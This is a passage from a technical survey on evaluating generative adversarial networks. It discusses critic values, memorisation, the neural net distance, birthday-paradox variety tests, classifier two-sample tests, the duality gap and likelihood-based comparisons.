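Suppose all the real data are at 0 and the generator puts all its samples at a point $t$, so $W_1 = |t|$. Let the critic be a straight line, $f(x) = wx$. Its mean output is 0 on the real data and $wt$ on the generated data, so the critic value is $-wt$.

| Generator's position $t$ | Critic's slope $w$ | Critic value | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
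| 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With the generator at 1, the critic value can be 1, 0.2 or −0.5, depending only on the critic. A slope of −1, the steepest the Lipschitz condition allows in this direction, gives the true distance. A critic with a positive slope scores generated data above real data, which can happen if it learned that slope while the generator was on the other side of 0.

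Now suppose the generator improves from 1 to 0.5 while the critic's slope goes from −0.2 to −0.8. The true distance halves, but the critic value doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 because the critic improved more than the generator did.

Gradient training can produce this pattern by itself. Suppose the generator starts at 1 with a flat critic, and both learn continuously at the same rate. The critic's slope $w$ changes at the rate $-t$ and the generator's position $t$ changes at the rate $w$, so $t = \cos s$ and $w = -\sin s$ after a training time $s$. The critic value is $\tfrac12 \sin 2s$. It starts at 0, when the generator is at its worst, and rises to 0.5 as the generator moves from 1 to 0.71. It then falls, reaching 0 when the generator reaches the data. The critic still has a slope of −1 at that point, so it pushes the generator past the data and the value turns negative.

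If the critic learns five times as fast and its slope can't go beyond −1, the slope reaches −1 when the generator is at 0.89. The critic's value then equals the true distance until the generator reaches the data. This supports giving the critic several updates per generator update, although a real critic has to learn far more than one number.

### Flat curves with changing samples

If the critic improves steadily, its value can stay flat while the samples get better. In a face experiment with a gradient penalty, Stanczuk and colleagues found that the critic's value didn't decrease, although the faces improved with more training. They explain that the loss reflects how well the generator performs against the current critic, not the Wasserstein distance. They judged the improvement by eye and in a single setting, but one counterexample is enough to show that the 2017 correlation isn't a general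 property of the method.

The opposite case appears in work on diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) trained a one-step generator, initialized with a diffusion model's weights. Their critic's input is a set of image features from a frozen pretrained network, mixed by a fixed random transformation. They tracked the FID and a "logit margin", which has the same formula as the critic value. After the first few thousand updates, the margin stayed high and almost constant, while the FID oscillated and then got worse.

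Li and colleagues suspected that the generator and critic had adapted to that one random mixing. When they replaced it with a new one in six checkpoints from between 5,000 and 30,000 updates, the margin fell from about 5.0 to about 0. This alone is weak evidence, since scrambling the inputs of almost any trained network would ruin its output. Their second test is more convincing, because they trained a new linear classifier for each mixing. From 2,500 updates on, these classifiers separated real from generated images less well under the mixing used in training than under a new one. The generator had apparently removed differences visible through its critic's mixing more thoroughly than other differences. When the researchers drew a new mixing every 5,000 updates, the late deterioration went away.

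This critic used a logistic loss, so its margin was not designed to estimate $W_1$. The problem could still affect a Wasserstein critic, which also gives the generator feedback through one network for the whole run. Flat curves have appeared when training failed (in the 2017 experiments), when faces improved and when images got worse, so a flat curve is no basis for deciding whether to stop a run.

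### A critic that memorises its training images

A critic trained on too little data can raise its value by recognising individual training images. Gulrajani and colleagues deliberately caused this by training large, unregularised Wasserstein GANs on 1,000 handwritten digits. They plotted the negative critic loss on the training digits and on held-out digits, and the two curves diverged with both weight clipping and the gradient penalty. With the gradient penalty, the training curve rose gradually while the held-out curve fell.

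A rise in the critic's training value or a fall in its validation value is weak evidence about sample quality, because memorisation by the critic can cause both. Suppose the critic's mean output is 5 on training digits, 2 on held-out digits and 1 on generated digits. The critic value is then 4 on the training set and 1 on the validation set. If the critic memorises more while the generator stays the same, these outputs might become 7, 1.5 and 1. The training value rises to 6, as if the generator had got worse, and the validation value falls to 0.5, as if it had got better.

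The gap between the critic's training and held-out values is more useful than either value alone. Both subtract the same mean output on generated images, so apart from the penalty term, the gap is the critic's mean output on training images minus its mean output on held-out images. A growing gap therefore means that the critic is overfitting to its training images, whatever the generator is doing.

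### What a low value can hide

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, studied the quantity that a critic of limited size can measure. They call it the neural net distance:

$$d_{\mathcal F}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{D \in \mathcal F}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}[D(x)]\,\big|$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the set of functions with outputs between 0 and 1 that a given network can represent. The formula is the dual form of $W_1$ with $\mathcal F$ in place of the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions.

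Unlike $W_1$, the neural net distance can be estimated from a realistic number of samples. One fixed critic's average output is easy to estimate. A network with $p$ parameters can represent many critics, but nearly equal parameters give nearly equal outputs, so only a limited number of these critics differ appreciably. Arora and colleagues proved that about $p/\varepsilon^2$ images, up to constants and logarithms, are enough to estimate the average outputs of all these critics simultaneously to within $\varepsilon$.

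The same theorem also shows what the critic can miss. If a generator outputs only a fixed set of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ randomly drawn real images, no critic with $p$ parameters can detect a difference larger than $\varepsilon$ between it and the full distribution, even if that distribution contains infinitely many images. Showing the critic more real images doesn't help, because the limit comes from its number of parameters. The fixed set could be the generator's training set or any other random draw of real images of that size.

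For a network with a million parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the formula gives 100 million images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Most training sets are smaller than that, so the theorem doesn't show that practical GANs have a problem. But the theorem only gives a number of images that is sufficient to fool the critic, and far fewer might be enough.

According to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017), a neural distance can tell any two different distributions apart if weighted sums of the available critics can approximate every bounded continuous function. But the set of critics must be small to guarantee that a distance measured on samples carries over to the full distributions. A larger critic can therefore detect more differences, but its value on a finite dataset is less trustworthy.

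Arora and colleagues nevertheless used the curve as evidence of quality. They trained a Wasserstein GAN with a mixture of five generators and five critics, and took its lower final value as a strong sign of better images. Its Inception Score on CIFAR-10 was slightly higher than that of a single Wasserstein GAN, at 4.04 against 3.82. But the two critic values aren't directly comparable, because one was measured with five critics and the other with one.

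### Counting images with the birthday paradox

To find out whether real GANs lack variety, Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, adapted the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is already about 50%, although there are 365 possible days. In general, if a generator produces $N$ different images with equal probability, the chance of at least one duplicate among $s$ samples is about

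$$1 - e^{-s^2/(2N)}$$

A duplicate therefore becomes likely once $s$ is about as large as $\sqrt N$. Arora and Zhang turned this into a test:

1. Draw $s$ images from the generator.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at these pairs and decide whether any of them are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new samples, to see how often a batch of this size contains a duplicate.

A generator with continuous noise almost never produces exactly the same image twice, so the test counts near-duplicates that a person would call the same picture. For faces, pixel distance was enough to find candidate duplicates, because the photographs are centred and aligned. For CIFAR-10, the test compared images using a trained classifier's features.

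For a DCGAN trained on CelebA, batches of 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Arora and Zhang square 400 to estimate that the generator produces at most 160,000 different faces. The formula gives a somewhat lower $N$ of about 115,000 for a 50% chance at $s = 400$, and about 89,000 for the 90% chance found at 640 faces. CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs, so the generator's variety was smaller than that of its training set. ALI, a GAN that also learns to map images back to noise, needed batches of 1,000 for duplicates to appear as often, which gives about a million faces by the squaring rule.

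Results on CIFAR-10 varied a lot between classes. The researchers tested a Stacked GAN, which had the best Inception Score they knew of on this dataset. For aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships, a batch needed 500 images to contain a duplicate more than half the time. For cars and frogs it needed only 50, which suggests the generator could produce about 2,500 different images of each, compared with 6,000 of each in the dataset. The closest training images looked quite different from the duplicates, so the generator wasn't simply copying.

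The estimate can be misleading if the generator produces some images far more often than others. If one image has a probability of 10%, a batch of 20 will probably contain it at least twice, even if the rest of the output never repeats. Arora and Zhang reply that such unevenness is a failure too. The test also requires sharp samples. They couldn't use it on variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, because the faces were too blurry to tell whether two were the same. Among generated bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples.

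Arora and Zhang also varied the size of a DCGAN's discriminator while keeping the other settings the same. The estimated number of different faces grew almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off. This fits the theory, although they call it a crude first test. The face experiments used ordinary GAN losses, while the theory also covers Wasserstein critics.

More direct evidence on Wasserstein GANs comes from StackedMNIST, a dataset that combines three digits into one colour image and so has 1,000 equally common kinds of image. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty produced 959 of them. The missing 41 make up 4.1% of the data. If each were at a distance of 10 from the nearest kind the generator produces, moving that mass would add only about 0.41 to the exact $W_1$. Even a perfect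 critic's value could therefore be small while whole kinds of image were missing.

### Why one image's score is not a quality score

A critic's value comes from averages, and its output on a single image can be almost arbitrary. Suppose again that the data are at 0 and the generator is at 1. The critics $f(x) = -x$ and $f(x) = -|x|$ are both optimal, since each gives a value of 1. But the first gives an image at −5 a score of 5, and the second gives it −5. Training doesn't determine the critic's output there, because no real or generated images are nearby.

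In *Discriminating Against Unrealistic Interpolations in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Petzka, Kronvall and Sminchisescu (2022) tried to use a critic to avoid unrealistic images and found its score a poor guide to realism. They scored 5,000 real and 5,000 generated faces with the critic from a pretrained Wasserstein GAN that produces faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The scores overlapped heavily, although people could often tell the generated faces from real ones. Tiny changes to the generator's noise input also moved the score across much of its range without visibly changing the face.

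The Lipschitz condition doesn't prevent such jumps in high dimensions. An image of this size has $3 \times 1024^2$ numbers, or about 3.1 million. Changing each by $\varepsilon$ moves the image a Euclidean distance of about $1{,}774\,\varepsilon$, and a 1-Lipschitz critic's output can change by as much. Changing each number by 0.0564 can therefore change the score by 100.

Petzka and colleagues found that training only the critic further made things worse. The critic scored bright lighting higher, which pushed their results towards extremely bright faces and white people. Training both networks a little further, with a higher learning rate for the critic, worked better. The critic's gradient then helped them find sharper images between two given faces, though its scores still didn't rank images reliably.

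### Does the choice of loss matter?

If a Wasserstein GAN's good samples come from its loss, that loss should produce the best samples when researchers tune every method equally carefully. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues tested seven GAN losses on four datasets. They used the same network design for nearly all the losses and tried 100 random combinations of training settings for each loss and dataset. They computed the FID every five passes through the data and kept the best value from each run. They then retrained the best combination 50 times from different random starting weights.

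The table shows the average FID for an ordinary GAN with the $-\log D$ loss and for the two Wasserstein GANs. Lower is better.

| | Digits | Fashion items | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| Wasserstein GAN, clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| Wasserstein GAN, gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any loss consistently beats the ordinary GAN. The gradient penalty gave by far the best faces and by far the worst digits of the three. The clipped Wasserstein GAN had a lower average than the ordinary GAN on all four datasets, but on digits the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The number of settings tried also mattered a great deal, since a worse method could beat a better one if it was tried with many more settings.

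These results come from one modest network design and small images, and larger networks might separate the losses more clearly. They still weaken one argument for trusting the critic value, that Wasserstein GANs must be minimising something close to quality because they produce good samples. The study could also have tested whether the critic value picks the same best runs as FID, since it had many Wasserstein GAN runs with the same critic design and an FID for each, but it compares the runs only by FID.

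### What researchers use now

Recent GANs and adversarially trained diffusion models mostly use other losses. Huang and colleagues built their GAN, called R3GAN, around a relativistic loss, which compares each generated image with a real one. With the critic giving real images higher scores, its loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{\,D(G(z)) - D(x)}\big)\big]$$

This loss uses the same difference in outputs as the critic value, but applies a logistic function to each pair's difference before averaging. If the function were linear, the pairing would have no effect, and the loss would be that of a Wasserstein GAN without a penalty. Huang and colleagues argue that pairing discourages mode dropping, because the generator can no longer succeed by pushing all its samples just past a single boundary. In their test on StackedMNIST with a small network, the relativistic loss recovered all 1,000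 kinds of image, compared with 693 for an ordinary GAN loss with the same penalties.

The penalties, called R1 and R2, also differ from the Wasserstein GAN's in that they push the critic's slope towards 0 on real and generated images, instead of towards 1 on the lines between them. In the one-dimensional example, a flat critic leaves the generator in place once it reaches the data, but a critic that still has a slope of −1 pushes the generator past the data.

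These penalties make the critic value harder to compare over time, because the value depends on their weight $\gamma$. For a generator at a small distance $t$ from the data, the best critic under this loss has a slope of about $-t/(4\gamma)$, so the critic value is about $t^2/(4\gamma)$. Huang and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ from 150 to 15 while training on large face images, which by this formula would make the value ten times as large for the same generator.

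Several newer systems also use relativistic losses. *GAS* (2025), which speeds up sampling from diffusion models, takes its loss from R3GAN, and so does *AgentGarten* (2026) for a renderer of simulated worlds. *VDOT++* (2026) applies a relativistic loss to video, and *Stable Audio 3* (2026) combines one with two other losses for audio.

The hinge loss is also common, for example in *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026) and *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026). In the second paper's version, raising a real image's score above 1 or lowering a generated image's score below −1 does not reduce the discriminator's loss. As long as all scores stay between these limits, the loss equals 1 minus half the critic value. Beyond them, the loss no longer reflects how far apart the real and generated scores are.

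In many of these systems, the generator minimises other losses besides the adversarial one. The renderer in *AgentGarten* also learns to match a larger model's output distribution, and *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* keeps the original diffusion loss. The generator can then improve in ways that barely change the critic's value. Wasserstein critics are still used in applied science, including in the 2025 studies of rainfall and porous materials.

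Researchers rely on FID to compare models. Huang and colleagues trained R3GAN until it converged and reported an FID of 2.75 on large face images, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. They also reported recall, a measure of diversity, and used the generator's loss curve only to show which versions diverged. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) also compares training settings by FID, and reports that its discriminator needed an R1 penalty to prevent overfitting. Li and colleagues judge their runs by FID and use the critic value to diagnose what went wrong. Readers can't tell from a reported FID how researchers chose the checkpoint, but Lucic and colleagues say they kept the one with the best FID.

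### When the curve is informative

The critic value is most informative within a single run, when the critic's design, the penalty weight and the learning rates stay the same. Even then, it is unreliable early in training, because the critic is still learning, and late in training, because the remaining improvements may be smaller than the changes in the critic. Between these stages, a large and lasting fall is reasonable evidence that the generator has removed differences the critic could detect.

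To test whether the critic is undertrained for the current generator, we can train it further against frozen generators from a few checkpoints, much as Grnarova and colleagues did with discriminators. Suppose the critic's value was 0.4 at one checkpoint and 0.3 at a later one. If extra training raises these to 0.45 and 0.35, the critic was slightly undertrained at both, and the later value is still lower. If it raises them to 0.45 and 0.9, the original value fell because the critic was badly undertrained at the later checkpoint.

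A second curve, computed on held-out real images, shows whether the critic is memorising its training data. If the two curves stay close, overfitting is unlikely to explain a change in the value. Neither check can detect differences beyond the critic's capacity, so variety needs a separate test, such as a search for duplicates or a count of the kinds of image produced.

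## Can a newly trained critic judge a finished model?

A newly trained critic can rank finished models more fairly than the training loss can, provided the critic design and the data are the same for every model. It can also score models that were not trained as part of a GAN. But its score has no natural unit and reflects only the differences that the chosen network can learn to detect.

### The procedure

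1. Before training the generator, set aside two groups of real images, one for training the new critic and one for testing it.
2. Train the generator and freeze it.
3. Start a critic of a fixed design from random weights, and train it for a fixed number of updates to separate the first group from generated images.
4. Report the critic value on the second group and on freshly generated images.
5. Repeat with several random starts, then do the same for every other model.

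Training a new critic on a finished model and testing it on held-out images removes several faults of the training loss. The generator no longer changes, so the critic can train for as long as we like without falling behind. Memorising images can't raise the critic's value, because the test images are new to it. The new critic may also find differences that the original critic misses because the generator was trained against it, as seems to have happened in Li and colleagues' experiment with random mixings.

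Training a new critic leaves other problems unsolved. The critic's slope limit is still unknown, although using the same critic design for every model should keep it roughly equal across them. The critic's training may also stop too early. Critics of the same design miss the same flaws, so if a small network can't detect mismatched eyes, retraining it from scratch won't help. And a single value still doesn't separate fidelity from diversity.

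### One network, trained two ways

Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) compared an independent critic with exact likelihoods in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*. A Real NVP is an invertible network with as many noise inputs as pixels, so the change-of-variables formula gives its density. They trained networks of three depths on 32 by 32 pixel CelebA faces, each once by maximum likelihood and once as a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping.

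They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each number in an image. Lower is better, and a model that assigns every image the same probability needs 8. The deepest network needed 4.27 on validation images after maximum-likelihood training. When trained as a Wasserstein GAN, it did worse than 8, and its likelihood deteriorated during training. All 19,867 validation images had low likelihoods, not just a few outliers, because the GAN had concentrated its probability in a region with almost no volume.

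Yet the GAN's faces looked more coherent. The difference was clearest for the shallowest network, which produced only locally coherent patches when trained by likelihood.

Danihelka and colleagues used the same design and clipping range for the independent critic throughout. They trained it alongside the generator, but the generator never received its gradients. The critic ranked the three likelihood-trained networks by depth, placing the deepest closest to the validation images. It gave the shallowest and deepest GANs about the same value, perhaps because both had trained against the same kind of critic.

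The two measures disagree about which training method is better. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz, 2020) cites this experiment and a similar one as cases in which each model scores better on the measure it was trained on. An independent critic is therefore not a neutral way to compare likelihood and adversarial training. But the two objectives are at least partly compatible. When Danihelka's team trained the shallow network on both at once, its faces were more coherent than with likelihood alone, and its likelihood was not much worse.

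Danihelka and colleagues also used the critic to check whether the generator had overfitted. Suppose the critic's mean output is 1 on generated images, 1.2 on the generator's training images and 2 on test images. The critic value is then 0.2 for the training images and 1 for the test images. The critic has trained on neither group, so its own memorisation can't explain the gap. The generated images probably resemble the training images more closely than the test images. They found such a gap with both training methods.

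### Does the critic's loss change the ranking?

There are many ways to train a critic, and each might favour generators trained the same way. Im, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training*, tested this with an ordinary DCGAN, a Wasserstein version, and a least-squares version, whose discriminator learns to output 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones. They then scored all three with new critics. Lower is better in every column:

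| | Digits, Wasserstein critic | Digits, least-squares critic | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein critic | CIFAR-10, least-squares critic | Bedrooms, Wasserstein critic | Bedrooms, least-squares critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN | 7.01 | −0.12 | 8.84 | −0.041 | 3.79 | −0.146 |
| Wasserstein GAN | 7.71 | −0.05 | 9.88 | −0.042 | 2.92 | −0.206 |
| Least-squares GAN | 4.50 | −0.13 | 7.10 | −0.054 | 3.37 | −0.173 |

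The critics showed no bias towards GANs trained with their own objective. Both ranked the least-squares GAN first on digits and CIFAR-10, and the Wasserstein GAN first on bedrooms. Their rankings differed only over second place on CIFAR-10. Maximum mean discrepancy, which needs no trained critic, ranked the Wasserstein GAN first on all three datasets.

The Wasserstein critic was noisier than the least-squares critic. Over ten retrainings on digits, its scores had standard deviations of 1.6 to 1.9, so the difference between scores of 7.01 and 7.71 means little. Statistical tests found significant differences between the GANs with the least-squares critic but not with the Wasserstein critic. Im and colleagues also trained critics on either 300 or 90,000 validation images of bedrooms and checked how often the two agreed. The least-squares critics agreed 88% of the time and the Wasserstein critics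 55%, which is barely better than chance.

The Wasserstein critic agreed with people most often. Volunteers compared pairs of 100-image sets from CIFAR-10 models, and the critic's ranking matched their choice in 128 of 131 pairs. The least-squares critic matched it in 122 and the Inception Score in 113. Some pairs may have been easy to judge, since the samples came from different stages of training.

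### A generator that only copies

The simplest way to produce realistic images is to store the training set and return pictures from it at random. Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz argue that a benchmark should give such a model a worse score than a generator that produces good new images. They compared it with a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty on CIFAR-10, using two common scores and a new critic:

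| | GAN | Memorised training set |
|---|---|---|
| Inception Score (higher is better) | 6.49 | 11.3 |
| FID against test images (lower is better) | 38.6 | 5.63 |
| New critic, against training images (lower is better) | 12.8 | 0.0002 |
| New critic, against test images (lower is better) | 12.9 | 14.7 |

Only the new critic preferred the GAN, and only when the real images came from the test set. This critic was a small convolutional network trained with a gradient penalty for 100,000 updates on batches of 256, so it saw about 25.6 million generated images. A GAN's images hardly ever repeat exactly, but if the images come from a memorised set of 50,000, each appears about 512 times, often enough for the critic to learn to recognise it.

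Gulrajani and colleagues also give a general reason why many scores miss copying. Suppose a score needs only $m$ generated images for an accurate estimate. By the birthday paradox, $m$ draws from $m^2$ memorised images contain few or no repeats, so they look like draws from an unlimited supply. Detecting copying therefore requires a large number of generated images. A score that needs only 224, for example, can't reliably distinguish the full distribution from a memorised set of 50,000.

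They tested this on 32 by 32 pixel ImageNet photographs by measuring how many training images a model must memorise to beat a well-trained GAN. Memorising 32 images was enough under the Inception Score, and 1,024 under FID. The model had to memorise 32,768 images when the critic had a quarter of the usual channels, and more than a million when the critic was full-size. So a larger critic is more sensitive to a lack of variety, as the theory of Arora and colleagues would suggest.

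Unlike in the procedure above, they trained and evaluated the critic on the same real images. A critic able to memorise generated images can also memorise a small test set, which inflates the critic's value. To see whether this changes rankings, they scored 64 GANs with different settings, once against 10,000 real images and once against 1,290,000. The two sets of scores correlated strongly.

The new critics also support the 2017 observation. Gulrajani and colleagues trained a large GAN on 50,000 images, pausing every 2,000 updates to train new critics from scratch. The new critics' values fell steadily throughout training, and this can't be a side effect of how the GAN's own critic was learning. They had no separate quality score for this run, but they argue that a good measure should improve steadily if the generator does. Across fifty new critics trained against one frozen GAN, the standard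 deviation of the values was only about 0.5% of their mean.

The comparison with other kinds of model is less convincing. The GAN scored 12.97, against 16.17 for PixelCNN++, which generates images pixel by pixel, and 18.11 for a variational autoencoder. The latter two scored worse than the memorised training set. But the newly trained critic used the same loss as the GAN's own critic, and Gulrajani and colleagues acknowledge that this may have favoured the GAN. They also reported the best of 64 GANs with different settings, while they ran each of the other models ten times with its published settings. Im's team found no such bias, but they compared only GANs, so their result doesn't rule out a bias towards adversarial training in general.

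*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) disputes that new critics solve the problem of copying. It requires a score to keep improving as a model produces more significantly different images, and it reports that neural divergences fail this requirement too. The theoretical paper *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) studies when a finite sample of real data is enough to pick the better of two models reliably. Ranking models depends on this comparison, which doesn't require an accurate estimate of either model's distance from the data.

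### Classifier two-sample tests

A classifier accuracy of 55% is easier to interpret than a critic value of 12.9, which means nothing by itself. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) proposed evaluating generators with an ordinary classifier in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. They label real images 0 and generated images 1, shuffle them, train the classifier on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both kinds of image come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guessing.

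We can then calculate how surprising an accuracy would be if the distributions were identical. With $n$ test items, half of them real, the accuracy would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,000 test items, the standard error of a chance-level accuracy is about 0.016. An accuracy of 0.55 is about 3.2 standard errors above chance, which would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tests. With 100 items, the standard error is 0.05, so the same accuracy would be only one standard error above chance.

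Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give a formula for the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. At the usual 5% significance level, if the classifier's true accuracy is 55%, the power is about 94% with 1,000 test items but only 26% with 100. However, testing on more images leaves fewer for training, which may lower the classifier's accuracy. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers such tests unsuitable for small datasets for this reason. It adds that counting right and wrong answers loses power, since a confident correct answer counts the same as a lucky guess.

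A statistically significant difference can be small. With a million test items, an accuracy of 50.2% is four standard errors above chance, although the classifier is wrong almost half the time. Chance accuracy also doesn't prove that the distributions are identical, because a better classifier might still separate them.

### Why perfect accuracy can't rank models

Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained DCGANs of various sizes on images of bedrooms and faces, for between 1 and 200 passes through the data. Tests that worked directly on pixels separated real from generated images almost perfectly for every GAN, however good the samples looked. Faint checkerboard patterns in the generated images were enough to distinguish them from real ones.

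A classifier needs only one reliable clue to reach 100% accuracy, so a model that produces beautiful bedrooms with a faint checkerboard gets the same score as one that produces static. The JS divergence saturates in the same way. A Wasserstein critic can still rank such models, but it may rank image models by differences people don't care about.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggested limiting the classifier or measuring how quickly it learns, so that models with obvious flaws score worse than models with subtle ones. In their experiments, they used features from a pretrained network instead of pixels, which made checkerboard artifacts matter less.

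Newer generators still have detectable flaws. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images*, Rafi, Rosa and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell real images from those generated by GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. To test whether the classifiers relied only on small artefacts, they blurred, shrank or otherwise simplified both real and generated images and trained new classifiers each time. For digits from a GAN, one classifier was still about 80% accurate after strong blurring, and another was about two thirds accurate on digits shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. For faces of 256 by 256 pixels, accuracy fell to chance only when they shrank the images to about 4 by 4, where little of the face remains.

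The flaws therefore go well beyond checkerboards. But the classifiers are extremely sensitive to small changes. In tests by Rafi and colleagues, they distinguished real digits from barely altered copies, for example with a slight blur or a few changed pixels, with over 90% accuracy. High accuracy therefore shows that the images differ, but the difference may be too small for a person to notice.

### The duality gap

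Most of these methods judge the generator alone, whereas Grnarova and colleagues' duality gap takes in the discriminator too. If $M(G,D)$ is the objective that the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises, the gap is

$$\mathrm{DG}(G,D) = \max_{D'} M(G,D') - \min_{G'} M(G',D)$$

The first term is the strengthened discriminator's objective, described earlier. Grnarova and colleagues also use it alone to score any generator that produces samples. The second term comes from the search for the best generator.

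The earlier example, with all the real data at 0, a generator at $t$ and the critic $f(x) = wx$, shows why the second term can help. Suppose $t$ and $w$ must stay between −1 and 1. The best critic against this generator achieves $|t|$, and the best generator against this critic achieves $-|w|$, so the gap is $|t| + |w|$. When the generator and critic learn at the same rate, they circle the solution forever. The critic value repeatedly passes through 0, which is also its value at the solution, but the gap stays between 1 and 1.41.

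The gap is also 1 if the generator is exactly right but the critic still has a slope of −1. So the gap is a good measure of whether training has settled, but a worse measure of the generator than its first term alone. In theory it also has the same weakness as the JS divergence. Grnarova and colleagues proved that, for an ordinary GAN with networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is at least as large as the JS divergence, so it could never fall below 0.69 while the distributions don't overlap.

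Sidheekh and colleagues point out that computing the gap exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the general case. Grnarova's team therefore start both searches from the current networks and keep them short. On CIFAR-10, estimating the gap with 150 steps took 27 seconds, compared with 120 for FID. The first term alone took 7 seconds. Short searches underestimate the gap, however. On a toy problem, one collapsed GAN's estimated gap rose from 10.0 to 12.3 when they increased the search from 500 to 2,000 steps, though the ranking of the five GANs they compared stayed the same.

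The gap needs no pretrained classifier, so it also works for data other than photographs. For simulated maps of matter in the universe, Grnarova and colleagues compared several measures with the errors in three statistics that cosmologists use. The correlations were 0.51 to 0.75 for the first term, 0.38 to 0.71 for the full gap, and 0.21 to 0.40 for FID. FID's were probably lower because its features come from a classifier trained on photographs.

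### Judging simulated particle showers

A larger test comes from particle physics. When a particle hits a calorimeter, a detector that measures energy, it sets off a shower of other particles. The standard simulation program, Geant4, is slow because it follows these particles in detail, so physicists train generative models to imitate it. *CaloChallenge 2022* (Krause, Faucci Giannelli and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 such models, including GANs, variational autoencoders and diffusion models. Each shower is recorded as 368 to 40,500 energy readings, depending on the dataset.

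They trained a new classifier to separate each model's showers from Geant4's and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random Geant4 shower higher than a random generated one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. They averaged the AUC over ten classifiers with different starting weights, and it varied little between them.

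On photon showers, the simplest dataset, the best models were diffusion models and normalizing flows, which are invertible networks such as Real NVP. Their AUCs were around 0.6, far enough from saturation that the classifier could rank good models.

The results also depend on the form of the classifier's input. A classifier trained on raw energies relies mostly on the brightest readings, which are orders of magnitude larger than the faint ones. Taking logarithms gives the faint readings more influence, but errors in them may not matter for physics. Krause and colleagues therefore trained a second set of classifiers on quantities that physicists use, such as the energy in each layer and the width of the shower. For photons, the two sets largely identified the same models as good.

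They also adapted FID by replacing its image features with these physical quantities. This score and the classifiers showed that even the best model differed from Geant4. A related kernel-based score was too noisy to distinguish some models from the reference.

Each AUC comes from a separately trained classifier, which makes close comparisons between models difficult, so Krause and colleagues also trained a single classifier to recognise which model had produced a shower. They then gave it Geant4 showers and recorded the average log-probability it assigned to each model. A high value means the Geant4 showers resemble that model's showers. This puts all models on one scale, but the probabilities must add up to one, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. The scores show which model is closest to Geant4 but don't show whether any model is close enough.

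A classifier can also show where a model goes wrong. An ideal classifier $C$ trained on equal numbers of real and generated samples gives the same output as the best discriminator of an ordinary GAN, so the ratio $C/(1-C)$ equals $p_{\text{data}}/p_g$. A ratio of 3 means the model produces such samples a third as often as it should. A ratio near 0 means such samples are much rarer in real data than in the model's output. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends looking at the whole distribution of these ratios. It also suggests checking the classifier by weighting each generated sample by its ratio, which should make the generated data match the real data.

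Classifier tests remain in use in other fields. *Normalizing Flow Emulator for Gravitational Wave Detection Probability* (2026) uses an AUC to check a model that estimates which gravitational-wave signals detectors would pick up. *Beyond Realism* (2026) combines a classifier test with measures of usefulness. One measure trains a classifier only on generated data and compares its performance on real data with that of a classifier trained on real data. Another measures whether adding generated data to the real training set improves the results. A model whose samples contain an obvious but harmless artefact could fail the classifier test and still do well on both measures of usefulness.

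## Where likelihood can be computed, does it settle which model is better?

Likelihood shows which model describes held-out data better, in the sense of being able to compress the data into fewer bits, but it doesn't show which model makes better pictures. A model can output noise 99% of the time and lose almost no likelihood, while a model with excellent samples can have a very low likelihood. Likelihood and sample quality still disagree in the diffusion models of 2025 and 2026.

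### Which models have a likelihood

| Family | How it makes an image | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive models, such as PixelCNN | One pixel at a time | Exact |
| Normalizing flows, such as Real NVP and Glow | Transforms noise with an invertible network | Exact |
| Variational autoencoders (VAEs) | Turns noise into an image with a decoder network | Lower bound |
| Diffusion models | Removes noise over many steps | Lower bound or numerical estimate |
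| GANs | Turns noise into an image with a generator | None |

An autoregressive model multiplies the probabilities of the pixels, each given the ones before it. A flow uses the change-of-variables formula. A VAE's likelihood is an average over every possible noise vector $z$, which is too expensive to calculate. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes suitable vectors $q(z|x)$ for each image, which gives a lower bound:

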